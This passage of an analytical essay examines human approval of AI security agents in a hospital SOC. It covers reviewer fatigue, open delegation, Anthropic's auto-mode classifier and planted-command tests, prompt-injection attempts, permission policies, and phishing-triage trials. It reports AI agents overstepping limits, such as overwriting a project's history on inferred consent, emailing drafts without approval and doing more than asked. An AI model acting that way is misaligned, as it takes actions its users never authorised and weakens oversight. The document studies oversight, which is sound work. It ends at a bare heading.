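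Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything is also generous. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers missed most of them even early in a session. Their later decline is consistent with Turan's model, but they started far below the level it assumes. If hospital analysts also started that low, adjusting the number of escalations would do little good, and it would be more urgent to find out why fresh reviewers miss so much.

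In Turan's model, the guard settles more cases alone to protect the reviewer's attention. At a capacity of 25, the safest setting lets 36% of actions run without anyone seeing them. So even a conscientious manager who takes fatigue seriously has a safety reason, apart from habit, to move decisions into the tool.

### Why the pace is hard to reverse

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect that once the hospital plans around quick approvals, it won't slow down again, even though it could in principle. A tool AI only informs or advises people, who carry out the actions, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that buyers will tend to replace tool AIs with agent AIs, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than $1/h$ times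 faster. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can never more than double the system's speed.

In the hospital, suppose an investigation takes ten minutes and an approval takes five, so approval is a third of the response time. If next year's service investigates in one minute, approval becomes five-sixths of it, and removing the analyst would cut the response from six minutes to one. Each improvement in the tool therefore increases the temptation to remove the analyst, even though the analyst is no slower than before.

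Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. One example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among its suggestions, and from about 2007 their contributions were increasingly mistakes that the other side could exploit. Gwern further argues that an AI learns and infers better if it can choose what to examine. An investigation service that decides which logs to query next should outperform one that works from a fixed bundle, so the hospital has a reason to hand over more of the initiative along with the integration.

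Google Maps controls no cars, and any driver may ignore it, but so many drivers follow it that its recommendations change the traffic, which then affects its next recommendations. Gwern calls it a "secret agent". A proposing service with no credentials could steer the hospital's defence in the same way if analysts nearly always followed its proposals.

The examples are less convincing as predictions about hospitals. In chess the result arrives within hours and nobody disputes it, so players could find out when the human had become a liability. A hospital seldom learns whether an isolation it approved was necessary. In high-frequency trading a tiny delay can cost the whole profit, whereas an analyst's extra two minutes matter only if an intruder is there and uses them. Gwern assumes that what the person adds is worth less than the time the person takes, and someone would have to measure whether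 that is true of containment. Gwern concedes that the law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but insists that the pressure will remain. Cutting off the wrong clinical server is the sort of rare disaster a hospital fears.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole economies, cultures and states. It argues that people keep institutions serving human interests both explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without them. A government has to keep its police and soldiers on its side, for example, partly because they can refuse orders. If machines do that work, citizens may lose the influence that came from being needed, even if they keep every formal right. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might rely on AI for advice on what to pass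 and how to word it.

While the hospital needs its analysts' labour, it has to listen when they object that the isolation policy endangers patients, but if it needs them only to click approve, it can replace anyone who objects. The analysts would then have the same formal power to refuse, but much less influence over the policy.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that give more control to AI. They also expect organisations to stop developing human skills in work that AI seems likely to take over, which makes the takeover more necessary. The hospital's unfilled post is a small example of this. They think rules requiring human oversight would serve mainly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome such a rule is, the greater the incentive to get round it. Their argument also bears on the view that bounded services stay bounded,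 because they maintain that the whole can drift away from what people want even while each AI system meets its specification exactly.

The paper largely assumes how strong these pressures are. It draws on historical comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens, and does not measure what an organisation loses by keeping people in its decisions. A hospital, for example, is competing with intruders in this matter, and does not lose patients to another hospital that contains them faster.

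Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict, organised opposition and changes of mind that have redirected earlier technologies. This is slightly unfair, since they do discuss whether states, markets and cultures might keep one another in check, and they think intervention is still possible. But they mostly argue that such checks can backfire, and do not show that the forces pushing towards drift are stronger than those pushing back.

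In the hospital, the opposing forces would be stronger against some errors than others. A surgeon whose screen goes dark during an operation will complain the same day, and the board may well restrict the services within a week. If the filter wrongly closes an alert, nobody will know to complain. Complaints can therefore correct a tool that isolates too much, but they do little about a tool that selects the wrong alerts, and selecting alerts was the first part of the decision to pass from the analyst to the tool.

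## The case for delegating openly under limits set beforehand

If the duty analyst approves nearly everything anyway, the hospital could delegate those decisions openly. People would decide in advance which machines the services may isolate, on what evidence and how many at a time. The services would act within those limits without case-by-case approval, and a separate check would block any action outside them. People would review the results and revise the limits.

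Supporters of open delegation accept much of the argument that decisions drift into AI tools. They consider approval of each action a weak safeguard and would rather use human judgement where there is time for it. Open delegation also makes someone responsible for handing decisions to the tools. When a tired analyst approves every proposal, the hospital's records still show a human decision each time, so nobody has much reason to test whether the tools can safely act alone. A director who signs a written delegation has a reason to test this.

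### The debate at RSAC 2026

Several security chiefs argued for delegation in March 2026 at RSAC, a large security conference in San Francisco. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* quotes Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, as saying that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one that AI agents carry out. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that he also said breakout times had fallen from over ten minutes to under thirty seconds. The lower figure is close to the fastest case CrowdStrike saw in 2025, but CrowdStrike's average was 29 minutes, so most intrusions leave defenders more time than he implied.

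Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, argued that organisations already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and prefer automated ones that they can prove over time. She also worried that checking AI actions would be boring, and wanted people on the loop instead. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said the company had already removed people from some cases where it had "100% certainty" that a pattern was harmful.

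In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Google Cloud's Godfrey (2026) calls for a "human over the loop" and predicts that AI will resolve or escalate more than 90% of Tier 1 alerts in 2026. The prediction is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that escalated every alert to an analyst would also fulfil it. Google sells AI defence tools, as do many of the companies that promote delegation.

Others at the conference disagreed, mostly about timing. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx told IT Brew that many organisations lack the security maturity even to take on more employees, so they are not ready for AI to control their security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he considers it his job to make that possible in future, since organised crime will adopt the technology too.

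A more basic objection came from outside the conference. In Help Net Security's *The CISO selling confidence in a market full of breach headlines* (2026), Hrvoje Englman, security chief of the IT services company Span, argues that autonomous isolation is not achievable because AI does not understand the business process. In real incidents, he says, senior leaders decide when to shut down a critical service. Priyesh Bansal of Cerebras Systems makes a similar point in SC Media's *Hype vs. Reality*: an agent may correctly identify an anomaly but not what its remedy would disrupt. Better detection doesn't answer this objection, because the hospital's services could detect that an intruder controls the radiology workstation without detecting that a surgeon is using it.

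Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed a way to decide when an organisation is ready to let AI act without human approval. The organisation would log the AI's decisions, have a person judge whether they would have made the same ones, and calculate how often the two agree. As the score approaches 100%, people would become confident enough to stop approving each decision. But a high score can come from a good tool or from an inattentive reviewer. If one proposal in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves them all gives the tool a score of 100%, while one who rejects only the dangerous ones gives it 99.5%. A hospital would learn more if its analysts decided before seeing the service's choice, and if it scored the dangerous cases separately.

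### Grading authority by consequence

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, told another RSAC panel that every organisation has to decide how much autonomy it will accept. The answer need not be the same for every action. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that he would automate according to consequence. An agent could take limited, easily reversed actions with little or no approval. Its authority would narrow as actions became harder to reverse, reached further or changed who has access to what. The hospital might apply this as follows:

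| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | What it affects | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs from a workstation | There is nothing to undo | One investigation | Act alone |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | Act alone and tell the analyst |
| Isolate a radiology workstation | It can reconnect the machine, but not recover a delayed diagnosis | A department and its patients | Ask the analyst |
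| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, unless this locks out the people who would do it | Much of the network | Ask the head of security |
| Isolate the server behind the infusion pumps | It can reconnect the server, but not undo harm to patients | Several wards | Never |

Englman and Slankamenac disagree less than they seem to. Slankamenac's example of a safe automatic action is isolating a single laptop, while Englman is thinking of actions on critical services, which the table leaves to people or rules out.

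*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can apply such rules. The software checks the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends any action that neither covers to a person. A rule that lets the services isolate "any machine with ransomware" therefore can't override the ban on isolating the infusion-pump server, and an action nobody foresaw goes to the analyst. The paper also notes that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while those that are too fine are a burden to maintain. Slankamenac adds that a prohibition belongs in the agent's permissions and not only in its instructions, as Drexler's argument requires.

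He also wants leaders to accept that perhaps one or two percent of the agent's actions will be false positives, which someone will have to reverse by hand. That standard would be hard to meet in the hospital. If the services isolated a machine for each of the year's 110 or so alerts from true attacks, they could isolate one by mistake for only one or two of the 1.1 million harmless alerts.

For cheap actions, the hospital could reasonably tolerate more mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that an intruder controls the machine, $L$ the loss that immediate isolation would prevent compared with waiting for approval, and $D$ the disruption if the machine is harmless. Assuming that an analyst would decide correctly if asked, acting at once is better when

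$$pL > (1-p)D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

Suppose $L$ is 20 for every machine. If $D$, the harm from isolating a machine that has no intruder, is 1 for a laptop, the service should isolate the laptop once $p$, the chance of an intrusion, passes about 5%. The threshold is 50% for a radiology workstation with a $D$ of 20 and about 95% for a server with a $D$ of 400. The services can estimate $p$ from logs, but $D$ has to come from people who know the wards. A policy that uses their values for $D$ could meet Englman's objection.

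By the same calculation, asking for approval is pointless when the analyst approves everything, because it prevents none of the disruption and still adds the delay. The hospital would do better either to let the service act or to forbid the action.

Reversible actions can also add up. Isolating one laptop in admissions is a nuisance, but isolating forty closes the department. The hospital therefore needs a limit on the total, such as five machines an hour, as well as a rule for each machine. Slankamenac expects attackers to plant text in emails, logs and tickets to push a defensive agent towards a particular action. Under open delegation, no analyst would check that action before the agent isolated the admissions laptops.

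### People and a classifier on the same commands

The largest direct comparison of human approval with an automatic check comes from coding agents. In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of auto mode, a setting in which a classifier, an AI model, reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user and sorts them into safe and dangerous. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user again has to decide which actions to allow.

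These tests included the experiment that planted one dangerous command in each session. Its 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor, knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the two failed together:

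| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. By Ghanem's formula, about 100 commands would have escaped both checks if their failures had been unrelated, but 110 did. The classifier's catch rate also stayed level through a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to 5%.

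These percentages may not apply directly to other settings. Besides Anthropic's stake in the result, the testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer might take more care with their own database, or be in more of a hurry. Each tester also saw only one planted command, and all the planted commands were plainly dangerous, so the study doesn't measure performance across the range of real risks.

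The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. When Anthropic first described the design, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. In those cases, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it took a request to tidy up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

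People also catch more when bad requests are common. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of them. The tasks and participants were different, so the gap between 45% and the testers' 13.6% may have several causes, but human reviewers can evidently do better than the testers did. A good defensive service would make few bad proposals, so the hospital's analyst would be in a situation closer to the testers' than to that of the reviewers in this experiment.

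Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The harm was graded by a model. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Outside companies ran some of the tests. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in what it read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

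Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Changes to the hospital's clinical servers would certainly count, so the evidence supports the top of the hospital's table more than the bottom.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot get an action approved. This would be worth copying in a hospital, which could give a checking service the raw logs and the proposed isolation but not the investigation service's account. But Anthropic's classifier compares each action with what a user asked for, and no hospital user asks for a particular workstation to be taken offline. The hospital's checker would have to compare the proposal with a policy instead, so its decisions could be no better than that policy.

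### Why people push back on plans

Users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. They seem to read the plans and have opinions about them, though they are not necessarily catching dangers, since they may just prefer another approach.

One likely reason is that a plan describes what the agent will do, while a prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

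Even a clear command can hide its effect if that depends on earlier steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send a file called "report" to the auditor, which seems fine, but it has built the file from the raw invoices. The experiment gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each and varied what they saw:

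| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

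Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. Reviewers took about twice as long as with a short description and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Timing probably matters too, because users review a plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work they want finished. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a design that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. It also notes that the coding agent Devin prompts users to approve its plan and, later, the finished code.

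The hospital could do something similar for each intrusion. The analyst would approve one plan to isolate the workstation, suspend the contractor's login and reconnect the machine after a clean scan. But approving a plan limits an agent only if something enforces the plan. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. The hospital's software would therefore have to reject any step that the analyst hadn't approved.

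### When users write the rules

A standing policy is in effect a plan for incidents that haven't happened yet. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by writing one. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

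One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The rule-writers blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided every action themselves and 54% for those who had the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided every action themselves was 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was less certain.

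Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so those decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the group that wrote rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because rule-writers saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". Writing rules may have made them feel protected. All three groups reported feeling very much in control, including the one that blocked least.

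Private information is the clearest case. Every action involving it that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that all these actions would be overreach, and "never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

The model-assisted group had the same difficulty. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved them 46% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, blocks a dangerous action itself. A hospital that buys an excellent detector of bad proposals may lose much of the benefit if it has the detector refer them all to a tired analyst.

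Yan's participants spent about eleven minutes on a simulation with nothing at stake, and had only four broad categories to choose settings for. A hospital's policy writers would have expert knowledge, records of past incidents and weeks to decide. But they too would be tempted to choose "ask", because it looks cautious and lets a committee avoid arguing over whether the services may isolate a radiology workstation. If they chose it for most kinds of containment, the analyst would still be overloaded despite the written policy. The result is therefore mainly a warning that people may avoid delegating even when invited to, rather than an argument against delegation.

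### Who writes and revises the policy

Slankamenac wants leaders to identify the processes that the organisation must not interrupt, and security specialists to turn those decisions into controls. He doesn't expect teams to shrink, because experienced people still have to set the agent's limits, check its work and handle what it escalates.

In practice, the supplier may write most of the policy. Anthropic fixes its classifier's instructions except for three parts, which customers can edit to set what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. The defaults include more than twenty blocking rules, and the company advises customers to edit the defaults instead of starting from scratch. This is sensible, because most customers would probably write worse rules. But a hospital that never edited the defaults would be delegating under limits set by its supplier.

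In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. Five predict the permissions from context without asking the user to specify them, and only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. The five commercial agents they examined did better at letting users revise permissions but were not always more open. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking when the permission was set to "Needs approval", apparently because it had inferred consent from the conversation. Michael and Roesner conclude that such products can appear to give users control while reducing it.

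Another option is to derive rules from past decisions. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Suppose analysts approved all 200 radiology isolations last quarter, and the software proposes letting the services carry out such isolations without approval. If fatigue had led the analysts to stop reading the isolation requests, the hospital's board would be basing the new rule on approvals given without review.

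AI can also write the policy itself. Englman told Help Net Security that having AI produce a first draft can cut a three-day task to one day. A board that signs such a draft after a quick read has given up the initiative much as the analyst did. Carelessness here has wider consequences than in approving the isolation of one machine, because a rule affects every machine it covers until someone changes it.

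Policy approval has the advantage that the board doesn't have to finish its review before an intruder reaches the next machine. The hospital could test a draft policy against last year's incidents, list the machines it would have isolated, and ask the wards how isolating them would have affected patients. It could also plant an error in the draft, such as moving the infusion-pump server to the list of machines that the services may isolate without human approval, and see whether any board member objects before signing.

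## Whether analysts' approval still changes outcomes

Microsoft has tested analysts on phishing triage, where a security team decides whether an email reported by an employee is a real attack. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the company's AI agent, and deliberately gave some of them wrong verdicts.

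### A trial with planted errors

Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious. The 52 analysts in the control group got their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email, could open a short explanation, and had the emails that the agent labelled malicious at the top of their queue. The other 59 had their emails sorted the same way but didn't know an agent had chosen the order, so that Bono could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts.

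The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to non-malicious and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, got the explanation written for a genuine one. He made false positives in the same way from harmless emails. Every queue contained one false negative and one false positive. The analysts who saw the verdicts also read that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct.

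| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% agreed | 82% judged it malicious |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% agreed | 65% judged it harmless |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% agreed | 48% judged it malicious |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% agreed | 17% judged it harmless |

A malicious verdict had little effect on what analysts decided. When it was wrong, 54% of the analysts who saw it agreed, but 48% of the controls made the same mistake unprompted, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. He adds that they spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the controls did, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9. (The published table labels these times as seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.)

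Seeing a verdict that wrongly called a malicious email harmless made analysts much more likely to miss it. Analysts who saw the false verdicts that Bono had planted missed 46% of these emails, while the control group, which did not see the verdicts, missed 17%.

Bono's conclusion about malicious verdicts is plausible, but the trial was small for testing it. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the comparison rests on 108 answers. By a rough calculation, those answers are compatible with anything from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. Analysts in both groups also missed about half of the false positives, so the absence of rubber-stamping doesn't show that they reviewed the verdicts well.

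It's also debatable whether the analysts were wrong to rely on the agent's "harmless" verdicts. They knew that 95% of these were correct, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. Relying on the agent also prevented many false alarms. The controls judged 35% of ordinary harmless emails to be malicious, compared with 14% for the analysts who saw the verdicts. Relying on the verdicts was sensible, but it made the analysts less likely to catch malicious emails that the agent had missed.

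### A hundred malicious emails

Bono planted errors at a rate that matched Microsoft's internal measurements, in which the agent detects roughly 80% of malicious emails. Suppose that 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them. At the trial's rates, analysts would find:

| Arrangement | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 65.6 | 16.6 | 82.2 |
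| Analysts read every email and see the verdicts | 70.4 | 10.8 | 81.2 |
| Analysts read only the emails that the agent flagged | 70.4 | 0 | 70.4 |

Analysts find about 82 without the agent and about 81 with it, but the share they catch of the emails it misses falls from 83% to 54%. A manager who looked only at the totals would not see this drop. The totals stay close because analysts do slightly better on the emails the agent flags, and it flags most of the harmful ones. If attackers learned to write emails that the agent classified as harmless, so that it flagged only 50, analysts who saw its verdicts would find 71, while analysts without it would still find about 82.

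The 83% probably overstates how well the human check works. Bono made his false negatives from emails that the agent had correctly detected, whereas a real false negative is an email that fooled the agent and may well fool people too. In terms of the formula that Ghanem borrows, errors planted this way do not reproduce the tendency of machine and checker to fail on the same cases.

In practice, the product works as the last row of the table describes. It closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono supports this arrangement because analysts mostly agree with harmless verdicts and reading those emails takes a lot of time. He combined the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest, rather than testing the arrangement directly.

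Bono argues that the productivity gains don't reduce protection, but his figures don't establish this. With the agent at 80% accuracy, he reports that analysts in this arrangement find 70% of malicious emails. He reports 79% for the controls, though his other figures imply 82%. After he adjusted for experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant. But a gap can be real without being significant, and this one is larger than the three points either way that Bono gave as an example of an acceptable change. Since analysts confirm 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flags, it would have to flag about 93% of all malicious emails for this arrangement to match unaided analysts. It exceeded that on the original emails, detecting all 11 malicious ones.

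The arrangement does save a lot of time. Bono estimates that analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute on the original emails, where the agent made no errors. This figure falls to 3.1 if the agent is 80% accurate and 20% of emails are malicious, and to between 2.0 and 2.6 if 30% are malicious. About four-fifths of the gain comes from analysts not reading the emails that the agent closes.

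In Microsoft's sample about 12% of reported emails were malicious, so 100 malicious emails would arrive with some 740 harmless ones. The agent would pass on about 100 of the 840 and close the rest. Analysts would need 22 hours to read the closed emails too, at about 1.8 minutes each, and would find 11 more malicious ones, or one every two hours. A hospital might think that worthwhile, since a single stolen password can let an intruder in. It could also have analysts check a random sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdicts. They would probably catch more of the agent's misses than if they saw the verdicts, but they would also raise more false alarms.

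The trial can also show whether outcomes would change if a script that always approved replaced the analyst. Of the 100 emails that the agent flags, 80 are malicious and 20 are harmless. Analysts would correctly release about 9 of the harmless emails and wrongly release about 10 of the malicious ones. Their review would therefore change about 19 of the 100 outcomes, making slightly more of them worse than better.

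Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. By that measure, the script would have beaten the analysts on the flagged emails. The better choice could be different for isolating a clinical machine, where a wrong action does more harm. If the 100 proposals were isolations, the hospital might prefer 10 missed intrusions to 9 needless shutdowns in radiology.

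### What analysts kept and what they cut

The trial took each analyst about an hour, which is too short for habits to form. Evidence from working SOCs is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues centre their survey on 87 studies of alert screening, and they class only a small number of these as tests in production or in the field.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a newer field study of an AI companion in a university SOC. Over 14 months, two doctoral researchers worked there as analysts, built the companion and then let other analysts use it. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the record of an alert), the companion searches the logs, looks up internet addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. All its tools are read-only. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets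 between late April and the end of July 2026.

Before the companion existed, Banstola and colleagues write, "the analyst was the integration layer", copying values from one browser tab to the next. The companion took over much of that work, and some or all of its text appeared in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%). Analysts seldom edited the investigation itself. They generally either kept nearly the whole draft or rewrote it, and they sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. They still did some integration themselves, adding their own screenshots to 51 reports and entering details by hand on 12 tickets where the companion's tools had found nothing.

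Analysts followed the companion's judgement less often than they used its text. Its verdict matched the filed verdict on 72 tickets, or 67%. The companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those involved a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel looks suspicious in a log, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information.

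The analysts also caught errors that they would have missed if they had simply pasted in the drafts. One draft treated a malware sample as if it were on a university computer, when the alert had only cited the sample as background. Another contained an internet address that the model had invented, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from.

When analysts changed the companion's verdict, they nearly always lowered it. The published counts imply that they filed all 38 of its benign verdicts as benign. Of the other 70 verdicts, they lowered 34 and raised 2. As in the phishing trial, they questioned alarms more than benign verdicts. But nobody planted errors here or reinvestigated the tickets, and because true attacks are rare, all 38 benign verdicts may have been correct.

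Approval was clearly not a formality in this SOC. Analysts kept the companion's recommendation on 74 tickets (69%) and struck it out on the other 34. These figures understate how willing they were to refuse, because a benign draft recommends no action and so leaves nothing to refuse. Of the 70 drafts with an uncertain or malicious verdict, analysts struck the recommendation from nearly half, in two cases because someone had already taken the action.

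Banstola and colleagues, however, found no ticket on which an analyst added an action that the companion had not proposed, even where the analyst raised the verdict. Each report therefore recommended only actions that the companion had proposed, and the analysts decided how many to keep. The companion may have proposed so much that there was nothing left to add, particularly as most of the alerts needed no action. But these records give little reason to expect that an analyst would have added a necessary step if the companion had left it out.

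The analysts also influenced the companion by rewriting its standing instructions. They could set the order in which it used its tools, when it should abandon a line of inquiry and how it laid out the report. On 55 of the 108 tickets, it ran under instructions that an analyst had written. Those drafts had a median similarity of 98% to the filed report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Heavy reuse of a draft can therefore mean that the analyst handed the investigation to the companion, or that the analyst designed how the companion would investigate. These figures don't show which is the case, because the keenest users may also have been the most likely to write their own instructions.

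Analysts also deleted the companion's statements of uncertainty on 26 tickets before filing. Deleting them is reasonable when the analyst knows why a tunnel is harmless, but a colleague who reads the report later sees a firm verdict and doesn't learn that the log evidence was inconclusive.

The setting favoured careful review. Analysts chose whether to use the companion and which tickets to give it. Managers allowed only experienced analysts to use it, so that mistakes were less likely to slip through. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The companion had no official approval and the analysts used it at their own risk, which Banstola and colleagues think encouraged caution. The researchers had also built the tool they were judging.

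Reliance grew even in these conditions. Analysts used the companion on almost no tickets in the first four weeks and on 48% in the last four. The biggest increase came after screenshots of the original sources were attached to each draft, which let analysts verify a claim without repeating the search. One analyst eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." These analysts could correct the drafts because they had experience of the network, but if working this way becomes normal, fewer people in the SOC will regularly assemble a case from the logs.

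### What practitioners say about checking

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in or manage SOCs at 17 organisations. The interviewees rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, which they blamed on time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity with the tool, and explanations that read well even when wrong.

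One SOC manager described how the decline might happen. The tool works, so people skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This closely matches the argument for drift, but Thurner and colleagues classify it as something the manager anticipated rather than saw. The interviewers had also put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it seem more important. But people also tend to understate their own lapses. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners worry about skipped reviews and that some reviews are skipped, but they don't show how many.

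Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The phishing trial gives this some support, because seeing the agent's verdict made analysts worse at catching its misses, while the effect on catching its false alarms was much less clear. But analysts still accepted about half of the false alarms. More false alarms would also lengthen a queue that is already too long, so the hospital would need to find extra analyst time.

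An analyst who asks an AI system questions keeps more of the initiative than one who receives a finished case. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC made over ten months. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that these analysts mainly used GPT-4 to make sense of commands, scripts and logs, and did not treat it as an authority on what to decide. Thurner and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about the meaning of commands.

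This is the best evidence here that analysts can use a general AI tool for months and still direct their own investigations. But an explanation can determine an analyst's decision even if it contains no verdict. If the hospital's analyst reads in the model's explanation that a command on RAD-14 is part of a routine update, the analyst will probably close the alert. The queries also show only what analysts asked, not how often they checked an answer before acting on it.

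The quality of the account matters too. In another experiment that Hahn and colleagues describe, Kramer and colleagues studied AI summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, they could save effort and improve readability and consistency. An approver who receives only the model's version may never learn that a detail is missing, but an analyst who helps write the summary has some chance of noticing.

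### What time pressure changes

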